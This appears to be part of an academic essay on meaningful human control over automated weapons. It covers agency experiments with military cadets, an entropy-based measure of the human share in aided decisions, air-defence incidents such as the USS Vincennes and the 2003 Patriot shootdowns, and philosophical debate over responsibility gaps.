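*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The cadets played drone operators and saw a grid showing groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two trials out of three, an enemy. Five allies would die if the cadets left the enemy alone, but an attack might kill any allies nearby. An attack that exposed 20 allies to a 10% risk would kill two on average, so it was better than doing nothing, but at a 50% risk it would kill ten.

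In one block of trials, the cadets had only a marker showing which allies were close to the enemy. In another, the software also rated the danger on a coloured scale, and in a third it recommended whether to attack. After each block, the cadets rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average rating fell from 84 with the marker to 72 with the danger scale and 59 with the recommendation, but intentional binding did not change.

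One explanation is that the cadets made and confirmed every choice themselves, with the same keys, in all three blocks. Berberian's autopilot took over whole steps of the task, while this software only gave advice. Binding might then depend on what people do, while ratings might depend on how much of the thinking they believe was theirs.

Alternatively, the cadets may have had weak binding to begin with. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* describes an experiment in which civilians showed less binding when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Junior cadets showed no such difference because their binding was weak even when they chose freely. If military life has already reduced a cadet's sense of agency, adding software may not reduce it much further.

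The same group later gave cadets either an aggressive or a conservative AI adviser. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports that the advice affected what cadets did in morally difficult trials, and that they reported less responsibility with either adviser than with none. Binding was stronger in the difficult trials than in the easy ones. In 2023 the group had found the opposite, with intervals shrinking by about 119 milliseconds in difficult trials and 146 in easy ones. Because similar tasks gave opposite results, it is hard to say what binding shows about a moral decision.

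The ratings are more consistent, but they may not be sensitive enough. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide on an attack. On a 200-point scale, the average responsibility rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it, and 73 with the longer limit and 71 with the shorter one. The shorter limit cut the time to examine the scene by almost three-quarters, yet ratings fell by about two points. If ratings tracked how much control people had, we would expect a much larger drop.

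Ratings can also repeat what the experimenter has told participants. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read about a legal decision that went wrong after an AI system had helped a human reviewer. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.6 on average when the AI had only organised documents, and 3.9 when it had done most of the analysis. They also rated the reviewer as having less control in the second case, but they had already read this in the story. Liu and Li acknowledge this overlap and don't claim that perceived control caused the difference in responsibility ratings.

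### Does binding measure agency at all?

Binding would be useful if it could detect a loss of control that people don't report, but several psychologists now doubt that it has much to do with intention. In a 2019 experiment, people who passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key still judged the key press and the tone that followed to be closer together in time than they were. Other researchers have found that binding depends on how likely it seems that one event caused the other, whether or not anyone meant to cause it.

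*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared people who acted alone, with another person and with a computer. The study seated 46 students in pairs. Each student held a motorised arm that moved a cursor, and used it to press one of two virtual buttons, which triggered a tone after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. When two people worked together, the cursor followed the average of their positions, and each could feel the other's pull. The computer partner chose a button at random and dragged the participant's hand towards it.

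The students knew that the computer was in charge. When asked to rate, from −3 to 3, whether they had pressed the button intentionally, they averaged 2.6 alone, 0.2 with another person and −2.2 with the computer. Their time estimates hardly differed, averaging about 495 milliseconds alone and 488 with the computer across the three delays. If binding measured the sense of agency, the interval should have seemed clearly longer with the computer.

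Within the human pairs, however, binding did correspond to agency. Students who said they had pressed the button intentionally showed more binding than those who said they had not, and they tended to lead the pair's movements. Woolford and Suzuki explain both results by predictability. The person who leads a joint movement can tell when the button will go down, while the follower has to react. The computer pulled so smoothly that the students could predict when the press would come, even though they weren't choosing it.

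This explanation fits part of Berberian's experiment. Under full automatic control, participants couldn't tell exactly when the autopilot would act, which may be why the delay seemed longer. It fits the other three levels less well, since participants always chose when to press the button. Woolford and Suzuki also used much shorter delays, and students judged these delays less precisely when sharing the cursor, which could have hidden a small difference. Their results show that binding can stay the same when someone has lost nearly all control and knows it, but not that binding has nothing to do with agency.

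Disobedience raises a further problem. In a brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets showed less binding than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so to help someone. This suggests that cadets don't take full authorship of such acts. But refusing an order is among the clearest ways a soldier can exercise agency, and Leveringhaus thinks the power to refuse makes human decisions about killing special. A low binding score is therefore some evidence of how refusal feels, but very little evidence of who decided.

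An army should therefore not use binding to certify that its operators are in control. A display that responded smoothly and predictably could produce strong binding even if the software chose every target.

### Does it matter how much control people feel?

The feeling of agency could still matter because it may affect how people work with a system. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on agency, warns that people who feel less agency may put in less effort, pay less attention and be less willing to accept a system's decisions. Telling operators what the machine is about to do may help. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two aircraft supervision experiments, reported in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, and found that advance messages improved performance and acceptance of the system.

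For weapons, greater acceptance is only good if the system is right. An advance message gives operators more control if it arrives early enough for them to stop the action, but a later one may increase only their feeling of control.

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, found that automation made people more cautious in a game of chance, although a common fear is that people who feel less responsible will more readily risk other people's lives. Players earned money with every pump of a virtual balloon but lost it if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, they averaged 17.0 pumps when they pumped by hand and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they told it to stop.

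In a second experiment, Chen and Zhang varied how much freedom players had over starting the inflation. Players' average rating of how in control they felt fell from 5.1 out of 7 when they chose both the key and the moment to 3.8 when the computer started the inflation itself. Players also let the balloon grow slightly less at the highest level of automation than at the middle one. In a statistical analysis, the sense of agency accounted for the whole effect of automation on risk.

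There are reasons to doubt this. Players with complete freedom felt most in control, but their risk-taking did not differ significantly from that at any other level of freedom. Players also rated their control after each balloon, so a good result may have made them feel more in control, rather than the other way round.

In a third experiment, a warning system that missed fewer balloons made players feel slightly more in control and take more risk. But the warning always came when the balloon was about half full, so players could work out roughly how much further they could go, and had a good reason to pump more regardless of how in control they felt.

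A game with small sums of money is also a poor guide to war. The cadets are a closer comparison. In the 2023 experiment, they felt much less responsible when the software gave a recommendation, but they did not attack significantly more or less often. So far, these experiments give little support to the idea that a weaker sense of agency by itself makes people more willing to attack. The danger that operators will follow bad advice from software doesn't depend on how they feel.

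### A formula for the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure a person's influence without asking anyone how they feel. Their measure is based on how uncertain the outcome remains once we know the machine's output. If we can then predict the outcome perfectly, the person has added nothing, whereas if the output doesn't help us predict it at all, the outcome depends entirely on the person.

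They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible result x, and entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because anyone who guesses "heads" will usually be right.

Suppose a weapon's software classifies each object as a target or not, and an operator then decides whether to attack. Let Y be the software's answer and Z the outcome, attack or no attack. The human share is:

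Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z/Y), which most textbooks write as H(Z|Y), is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the software's answer. The share runs from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose the software says "target" half the time, and the operator departs from its answer at random in 5% of cases. Attacks then happen half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once we know the software's answer, we have a 95% chance of predicting the outcome correctly:

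H(Z/Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

The human share is 0.29 / 1, or 0.29. If the operator departs from the software in only 1% of cases, the share falls to 0.08.

This operator changed the software's answer in 5% of the cases but has a share of 0.29, because the formula counts unpredictability and occasional departures are hard to predict. The share is therefore not the percentage of cases the operator decided. Other operators using the same software would score as follows.

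| What the operator does | Human share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 0 |
| Departs from it at random in 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| Departs from it at random in 5% of cases | 0.29 |
| Departs from it in 5% of cases, always because it is wrong | 0.29 |
| Tosses a coin and ignores it | 1 |
| Always does the opposite of what it says | 0 |

(The fourth row assumes that the software's mistakes are equally common among its "target" and "not a target" answers.)

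An operator who decides by coin toss gets the highest possible score on Douer and Meyer's measure without exercising any judgement. An operator who catches every mistake scores the same as one who overrules the software just as often but at random. Douer and Meyer say they are measuring causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral responsibility and from the duties of a role. But the score is odd even as a measure of causation, since an operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends determines every outcome and still scores 0. The score is therefore best understood as the part of the outcome that can't be predicted from the machine's output.

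### What the model implies for weapons

Douer and Meyer use the formula to calculate what the human share would be if an operator combined the software's answer with their own observations as well as possible. The result depends mainly on how well the operator and the software can each tell targets from other objects. They measure this ability as the number of standard deviations between the average reading for targets and the average reading for other objects.

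The human share falls below 20% if the software is more than twice as able as the operator, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as able. When their abilities are equal, the human share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor, because an operator has little reason to listen to a poor adviser.

The human share also depends on how far the operator's priorities differ from those built into the software. If the software is three times as able as the operator and both weigh mistakes in the same way, the human share is below 10%. It rises to 40–50% if they require very different amounts of evidence before an attack. An officer who cares far more about civilian deaths than the software's designers did should overrule the software more often, even if it is better at recognising targets.

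The model gives the same score to an operator in the loop and one on the loop, because both can decide whether an attack happens. But the two are equal only if the operator has enough time to decide, and the model does not account for time. If time runs out, the attack goes ahead only when the operator is on the loop.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because a person with the final say may have little effect on the results. The calculations support this, but they don't show that a low human share is always bad. A good operator who receives a much better aid should follow it more, which lowers the operator's measured share. An army could raise that share by installing worse software or telling operators to overrule it at random, but neither change would protect anyone.

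A careful officer can also get a low score. An officer who spends a day on every file and finds that the software was right each time scores 0, the same as a colleague who approves the same names without opening the files. The careful officer would have rejected any weak case, but the formula only averages what happened in the cases that came up.

A different measure, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, assigns a person responsibility for a single outcome. The score is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. If five officers vote for a strike and three votes are enough, two others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each officer scores 1/3. If a strike needs one officer's approval, N is 0 and that officer scores 1. Douer and Meyer reject this measure for designing systems because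 it assesses one known outcome after the fact and ignores probability. But an officer who follows the software 99% of the time can have a share of 0.08 in the average outcome, which reflects the officer's habits, and still score 1 for each strike on Chockler and Halpern's measure, because the officer had the power to refuse it.

The score also depends on which cases we count. Lavender gave its users a list of suspects. If we count only the people on such a list, the software's output is always "suspect", so it can't help us predict which names an officer will reject. An officer who rejected 5% of the names would then score 1. If we instead count everyone the software assessed, and it flagged one person in ten and the officer never saw the rest, the same officer would score about 0.06. The second figure is more informative because it includes the software's earlier decisions about whom to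 list.

A low human share does not support the constitutive claim either, because the formula only measures how well one thing predicts another. A ferry captain who cancels the crossing whenever the forecast predicts a storm, and only then, has a share of 0 measured against the forecast, but the forecast is not the captain's partner in the decision.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments that compared the human share the model predicts, the share calculated from people's actual choices, and how responsible people felt. People felt more responsible in conditions where the model gave them a larger share. In one analysis, their actual choices accounted for about half of this effect, so their sense of responsibility was related to their influence but also reflected other things about the situation.

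Two simpler figures would reveal more about whether operators are exercising judgement: how often they reject the software's correct recommendations and how often they reject its mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases. An operator who overrules it at random 5% of the time has the same human share as one who overrules it only when it is wrong. But the first rejects 5% of both its correct recommendations and its mistakes, while the second rejects all of its mistakes and none of its correct recommendations. To calculate these figures, an army has to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong, which may be very difficult when the person in question was killed in a strike.

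## How do weapons already in use change what counts as human control?

A measure such as Douer and Meyer's can show how much influence an operator has, but not how much an army or the public will accept as control. According to the conceptual claim, that standard changes as people get used to working with machines. Bode developed a version of this claim with the political scientist Hendrik Huelss. She later examined it with Tom Watts, another international relations scholar, by studying the missiles and guns that defend ships, bases and cities from air attack. Some of these weapons have shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, so official investigators have examined what the operators knew and did.

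### From routine to standard

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, argue that rules about weapons can develop from how armies use them, not only from what governments agree is acceptable. They define norms as standards of appropriateness, and what seems appropriate depends on who is judging. Lawyers and the public may ask whether a practice respects human rights, while a military unit may ask whether it works, saves time and follows orders. Bode and Huelss call the military unit's standards "procedural norms". They think that procedures can change what people regard as right, whereas many scholars assume that procedures only put deeper principles into effect.

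Bode and Huelss begin their argument with design, training and use, where engineers and officers have to settle practical questions that the law doesn't answer in detail, such as whether a crew must approve each launch or can only cancel one. In another paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations, they call these choices "non-deliberative" because they usually happen without anyone stating or debating a principle. As more units work in the same way, the arrangement becomes normal, and people judge the next weapon against it. If crews have long had ten seconds to cancel a launch, a new system that gives them ten seconds will not seem alarming. Bode and Huelss believe that air defence has already produced an unspoken norm of this kind, which makes it harder for states to agree on a stricter one.

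In *Deciding on Appropriate Use of Force*, Huelss (2019) distinguishes what is statistically normal, meaning what most people do, from what law or ethics requires. For example, the American surveillance programme SKYNET analysed data from 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan to learn what ordinary movement looked like, and flagged people who departed from it. It identified Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, as a possible member of al-Qaeda because of travel and calls that were part of his reporting. The average had become a standard, though nobody had decided that travelling like a reporter was suspicious. In *Norms are what machines make of them*, Huelss argues more generally that weapons present their operators with a particular picture of reality, and that norms formed around this picture tend to replace political decisions about when to use force.

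The way states use weapons has changed standards before. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) suggest that access to armed drones made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states that had previously understood the law differently. In an earlier article (2017), they mention the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined norms that states had agreed on.

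At Nuremberg, the judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rules on submarine warfare, but they did not base his sentence on those breaches, because British and American submarines had also sunk ships without warning. The rule lost much of its force even though its meaning hadn't changed. Something similar could happen to the standard of human control if armies still understand it but nobody punishes them for ignoring it.

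Bode and Huelss acknowledge that procedural norms can also work against autonomy. Armed forces are built around control, and the US military has cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending heavily on them. This makes the argument more realistic but harder to test, because either more automation or less could be attributed to a procedural norm. The theory is informative only if it predicts which way a norm will move. Bode and Huelss expect the speed and other advantages of autonomous weapons to outweigh this resistance, and the first armies that use them to put pressure on the rest to follow.

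### Twenty-eight air defence systems

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range weapons used as a last line of defence, such as the Phalanx gun. Another eleven, including the American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, protect a wider area, and six defend against ballistic missiles. These systems generally have a manual mode, in which an operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system can detect and fire on targets within limits that people have set.

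The human role in air defence shrank gradually. In the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, although their Mark 14 gunsight corrected for how far the aircraft would move before the shells arrived. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and navies began to look for weapons that could react faster. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and later software updates automated more of the work in air defence systems. Bode and Watts conclude that operators went from actively controlling these weapons to supervising them. Operators have little to do when the system works but an extremely hard job when it fails, much as Bainbridge observed in industrial plants.

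Five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds to engage a target after detecting it. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts doubt that anyone can think properly about a target and, if necessary, stop the attack in so little time.

These numbers come from public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and describe how fast a system can work in automatic mode, not how long crews usually have. Bode and Watts note that the rules crews operate under are often secret, and that armed forces may leave a weapon's automatic functions switched off. The catalogue is therefore good evidence of how small the human role can become, but weaker evidence of how small it usually is.

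There is some direct evidence that people use existing weapons as a benchmark. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, considered whether such a treaty would affect Iron Dome and Phalanx. It concluded that they "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control", even though it had every reason to set a demanding standard. Bode and Watts think that judgements like this overlook how far existing systems have already influenced the debate.

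But the campaign also gave reasons for its conclusion, saying that both systems operate within tight limits, aim at munitions rather than people, and let a person override them. Someone who had never heard of Phalanx might find these reasons convincing, since a mistake about an incoming rocket is usually less serious than a mistake about a person. To show that familiarity influenced the campaign, we would need to know whether it would have been stricter about an unfamiliar weapon with the same features.

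### What happens when the operator does nothing

*Technology and Agency in International Relations*, an E-International Relations review of a book Matthias Leese edited with Marijn Hoijtink, summarises Leese's account of levels of automation, which explains why small differences in the human role matter. A weapon can advise its operator, ask for consent, attack unless the operator objects, or attack without giving anyone a veto. Leese argues that each arrangement helps produce a different use of force, because some make a shot more likely than others. People could call several of these arrangements "meaningful human control", even though they have different consequences in combat.

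Suppose software labels 100 objects as incoming missiles, but five are friendly aircraft. The operator runs out of time to judge 20 of the 100, including one of the aircraft. If the system needs the operator's consent to fire, it fires at none of the 20, so 19 missiles get through and the aircraft survives. If the operator has only a veto, the system fires at all 20, including the aircraft. The outcomes are very different even though the operator, the software and the enemy are the same.

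Bode and Watts use a similar scale, from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and argue that when a system works at machine speed, requiring an operator's consent can in practice amount to giving the operator only a veto. This is true only if operators consent by default. If they withhold consent whenever they are unsure, the two arrangements remain very different. Whether consent still works therefore depends on how crews behave, which an army can influence through training.

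People can also often change the level of automation. Patriot has manual, semi-automatic and automatic modes, so an order can change the crew's role during a battle.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and weapons and can track many targets at once. Bode and Watts reconstruct the event largely from the Pentagon's investigation and later accounts by journalists and military researchers.

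The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from a shared civilian and military airport. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. They sent warnings and took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility, although the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the channels they used. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51. The Pentagon's investigation found that he had "an extremely short decision window".

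Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, when it was climbing. A change of track number may explain the mistake. Aegis had first given the airliner the number 4474, then automatically replaced it with 4131 and gave 4474 to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change. The officer responsible for air defence could have discovered the mistake by checking the display, which showed the airliner climbing.

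The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as its designers intended. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgement. A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, did not have Aegis but received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. This suggests that a captain could judge correctly from the data in the time available, although the comparison is imperfect because the Vincennes was in the middle of a fight.

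The case supports the causal claim, because an automatic change of label may have contributed to a fatal mistake, but it gives weaker support to the conceptual claim. Bode and Watts report that the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis displays, so it treated the crew's confusion as a fault to correct. The standard for opening fire had also fallen before the incident, but because of orders rather than the Aegis system. The United States gave its captains more freedom to shoot first after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in May 1987, killing 37 sailors.

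### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot incidents are better evidence for Bode and Huelss because the human role had shrunk over several years. Patriot was originally an anti-aircraft system, but its manufacturer adapted it to intercept ballistic missiles shortly before the 1991 Gulf War. US forces used it in automatic mode in that war. Officially, it destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report later put its success rate below 9%. The Army nevertheless became so confident in Patriot that it used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

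In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Iraq shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F-18. Three airmen died in these incidents, which were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Bode and Watts quote, found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. A 22-year-old lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision. The inquiry described Patriot crews as "trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Patriot had compared the Tornado with anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. It had also sent an electronic request for the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no answer. The inquiry listed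 the Tornado's identification equipment among the factors it examined, so Patriot may not have been the only thing at fault.

The Army already knew about some of these weaknesses. Patriot's identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote a study with Anna Mares that criticised the Army's "blind faith in technology".

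Huelss notes that the crew escaped blame because they had followed procedures, and takes this to mean that a procedural norm of acceptable human control had formed. That is a reasonable reading of how the Army judged the crew. But soldiers can be blameless for following a bad rule, and the British inquiry held the procedures themselves to a standard when it criticised the training and the system's classification rules.

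The Army also tightened control afterwards, and Patriot crews now need specific permission from an Air Force authority before they engage a target. Hawley complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile may arrive before crews get permission. Bode and Watts report that planned tests of better training never led to major changes. The Army evidently did not accept the loss of two friendly aircraft as a normal result of automation, but it responded by adding an approval and did little to give operators more expertise.

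A 1987 law provides better evidence of a lower standard. It forbids American ballistic missile defences from using lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". No official text has defined an affirmative human decision, and Hawley says the law has had little effect on how engineers design these systems or how crews operate them. In practice, he argues, having "a warm body at the system's control station" is enough. If he is right, people have come to accept very little as the human decision that the law still requires.

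Even this example doesn't prove that the standard fell. If nobody ever defined the phrase, the Army may have read it loosely from the start. To show a change, historians would need evidence that officials in 1987 expected more from the operator than their successors did.

### Drones that finish the approach in Ukraine

A newer case is the war in Ukraine, which the Australian Army Research Centre in 2026 called the most operationally significant source of evidence about uncrewed systems in modern history. Both sides fly small attack drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jamming or hilly ground often cuts the signal just before the drone reaches its target, so Ukrainian developers offer software, known as terminal guidance, for the final approach. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it until impact without further approval, even if the signal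 is lost.

Terminal guidance increases one part of the pilot's control by making the drone more likely to hit the vehicle the pilot chose. It reduces another part because, if the signal is lost, the pilot can't call off the attack when a civilian walks up to the vehicle, or steer the drone back if the software starts following a different vehicle.

A drone with terminal guidance steers itself to the target in the last part of its flight. Under the Pentagon's definitions it is semi-autonomous if a person selected the individual target. Gunners have made similar choices for decades with anti-tank missiles that guide themselves after launch. Bode and Huelss could say that those missiles made it normal to choose a target and then lose the power to intervene, so few people object when a drone works in the same way. A sceptic could answer that armies are applying the old and sensible standard that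 a person must choose what the weapon hits. Armies would accept terminal guidance under either explanation, so their acceptance isn't evidence for one over the other.

A better test would come if the software did more, for example if it could switch to another vehicle after losing the first, or choose any vehicle in an area the pilot had marked. In those cases, the pilot would not have chosen the particular vehicle attacked. If commanders still said that the pilot controlled the attack, and cited existing terminal guidance as their reason, that would be good evidence for Bode and Huelss's view.

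Not every AI-equipped drone in Ukraine has reached that point. The defence researcher Kunertova found that experiments with AI-powered drones were progressing, but that forces still needed to define clear roles for autonomous systems. Weapons change quickly in this war, so even a year-old assessment may understate what the newest drones can do.

### A new standard, or an old one that armies don't meet?

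The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished a habit, which is what people regularly do, from a social rule, which people also use to criticise those who depart from it. Most drivers on a motorway may exceed the speed limit, but this doesn't change the limit or what "speeding" means. Huelss's statistical idea of normality describes a habit. To show that a norm has formed, Bode and Huelss also need evidence that people treat the usual practice as a standard, for example by criticising an operator who takes longer than usual.

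Bode and Watts call human control of air defence systems "meaningless" both because operators can't deliberate and because human control has come to mean less over time. They judge crews by whether operators understand how the system selects targets, know what is happening around them and can question its output. But if everyone's standard for human control had fallen, they could not criticise the crews in this way.

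They could reply that norms belong to particular groups, so air defence officers may have adopted a lower standard while human-rights lawyers kept the old one. This is plausible, and it makes the conceptual claim more precise, because we then have to ask whose standard changed. It also makes the claim less dramatic, because outsiders can still recognise and correct a lower standard inside one branch of an army.

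Some failures look much more like breaches of an existing standard than signs of a new one. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran. According to the Iranian account, the operator tried to get permission to fire but couldn't reach a superior, and had about ten seconds to decide. Iranian officials blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this shifts responsibility from the system's design to the person at the bottom of the chain of command. They may well be right, but the operator's attempt to get permission suggests that it was still required. A standard can remain in force even when the system makes it almost impossible to meet. This may also apply to the short approvals that officers described in Gaza.

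The conceptual claim also combines a change in what people mean by a word with a change in how much they require. When governments lowered the amount of lead they allowed in drinking water, they changed what they accepted as safe, but "safe" still meant that the water wouldn't harm people. The 1987 law and the campaign's verdict on Phalanx are mainly evidence of how much control people accept as enough, and neither shows that anyone now means something different by "control". For a regulator, though, a lower requirement may matter as much as a new meaning.

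### Did law and doctrine come first?

Bode and Huelss emphasise how practice influences rules, but law and military doctrine have also influenced which weapons exist. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles. Work on these systems slowed, while work on shorter-range air defence continued. States later banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fully developed them. Both agreements came before widespread use and helped to prevent it.

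Doctrine can also determine how people describe a weapon. In 2017 British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". By that definition, a weapon could find and attack targets by itself without counting as autonomous. A House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with those of other countries. By defining the word so narrowly, officials made existing and planned weapons sound less controversial without waiting for soldiers' habits to change.

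The speed of enemy weapons could also explain both the smaller human role and the lower standard. As missiles became faster, navies bought systems that reacted more quickly, and officers may have accepted less human involvement because they thought they would otherwise lose the ship. In that case, the standard would have fallen because of the threat, not because the practice had become familiar, and officers might return to the old standard if the threat went away.

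These explanations are compatible. Looser orders gave captains more freedom to fire after the attack on the USS Stark, while experience in combat led to stricter orders after the Patriot incidents. The history of air defence doesn't show that either practice or doctrine always comes first.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Historians could compare design requirements, training manuals and accident inquiries for the same weapon over several decades, paying particular attention to the order in which they changed.

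| Possible finding | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Manuals reduced the operator's role only after crews had worked that way for years | Practice changed the standard |
| Planners specified the smaller role before engineers built the system | Doctrine shaped the system |
| Crews and inquiries describe rushed decisions as lapses or emergencies | The standard stayed the same, and armies failed to meet it |
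| Officials approve a new weapon because an older one gave operators equally little time | Existing weapons became the benchmark |
| Officers accept less human involvement only where enemy missiles are very fast | The threat explains the change |

Researchers who track how the operator's role changes, for example along Bode's spectrum, would also need to record what people said the role should be. Otherwise they could show that operators were doing less without knowing whether anyone had come to think the smaller role was enough.

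An experiment could test whether familiarity with existing weapons lowers the standard for human control. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of officers to read about Phalanx, including how little time its operators have, and the other half to read about something unrelated. They would then describe an imaginary weapon to all the officers and ask whether its operator has enough control. If the officers who had read about Phalanx accepted the imaginary weapon more readily, existing systems would be influencing what people count as enough control. Researchers could then tell both groups that the imaginary weapon attacks people, not missiles. If the officers who had read about Phalanx still accepted it more readily, they would be carrying over a standard from a case where the campaign's reasons applied to one where they don't.

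Such an experiment could detect only a short-term effect, while Bode and Huelss describe a change that takes years. A survey that put the same cases to new officers every few years could detect a slower change. It would need to start before an army adopted the weapon, because afterwards nobody could be sure how much human control its officers used to consider enough.

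## What makes human control meaningful, and who can be held responsible?

How much control an army ought to demand over its weapons depends on what the control is for. Surveys of officers could show only how much control an army accepts as enough. Battaglia takes three purposes from work by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini: a person should be able to stop a weapon that malfunctions, somebody should be responsible when it causes wrongful harm, and humans should keep making the decisions about people's lives. Much of the philosophical work on "meaningful human control" focuses on responsibility, because many writers fear that autonomous weapons will kill people unlawfully and nobody will be to blame.

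### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Kneer and Christen (2024) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* that the argument starts from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they can sufficiently control. If a wheel comes off a well-maintained car and causes a crash the driver could not have foreseen, the driver is not to blame. Matthias argued that the makers and users of machines that learn can be in the same position, because the machines' behaviour changes over time and is hard to predict. It makes little sense to blame the machine either, so in such cases there is nobody to hold responsible.

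Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned and that the machine knows what it is doing. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer for a decision the machine reached by itself, as it would be to blame parents for what their children do after leaving home. He also thinks the machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment and a machine cannot suffer. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies must not use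 such weapons.

Matthias's argument applies to many more systems than Sparrow's example does, because it requires only an unpredictable machine, not one that understands surrender and kills anyway.

### Is there really a gap?

Several philosophers deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders have more control over the harm these weapons do than the argument for a gap assumes. Sven Nyholm compares people who use autonomous systems to supervisors, who must sometimes answer for what the people under them do. Others, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, accept that gaps may occur but think that a weapon's benefits could outweigh them.

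Those who deny that there is a responsibility gap are right about foreseeable failures. If tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle about once in 200 strikes, a commander who orders 200 strikes has accepted roughly one wrong attack. Not knowing which strike would go wrong is no excuse. If a failure was unforeseeable and everyone took proper care, the death is more like one in a crash caused by a loose wheel. We don't usually think there is a responsibility gap whenever an accident is nobody's fault.

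Sparrow could reply that when a machine decides to kill prisoners, the killing is not an accident. But the more the machine's decision resembles a person's, the less obvious it is that the machine can't be held responsible for it.

A responsibility gap can still arise when several people each know only some of the relevant facts. A tester may know that a weapon fails in fog, while the commander who launches it in fog does not. This can happen in any large organisation, but it is more likely with software that few people understand and that changes often.

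Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility: deserving blame, being able to explain what happened, a public body's duty to explain its decisions to citizens, and being aware of one's duties beforehand. An inquiry could explain exactly how a strike went wrong without finding anyone who deserved punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall wrongly on an operator who had little control over the system that failed. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

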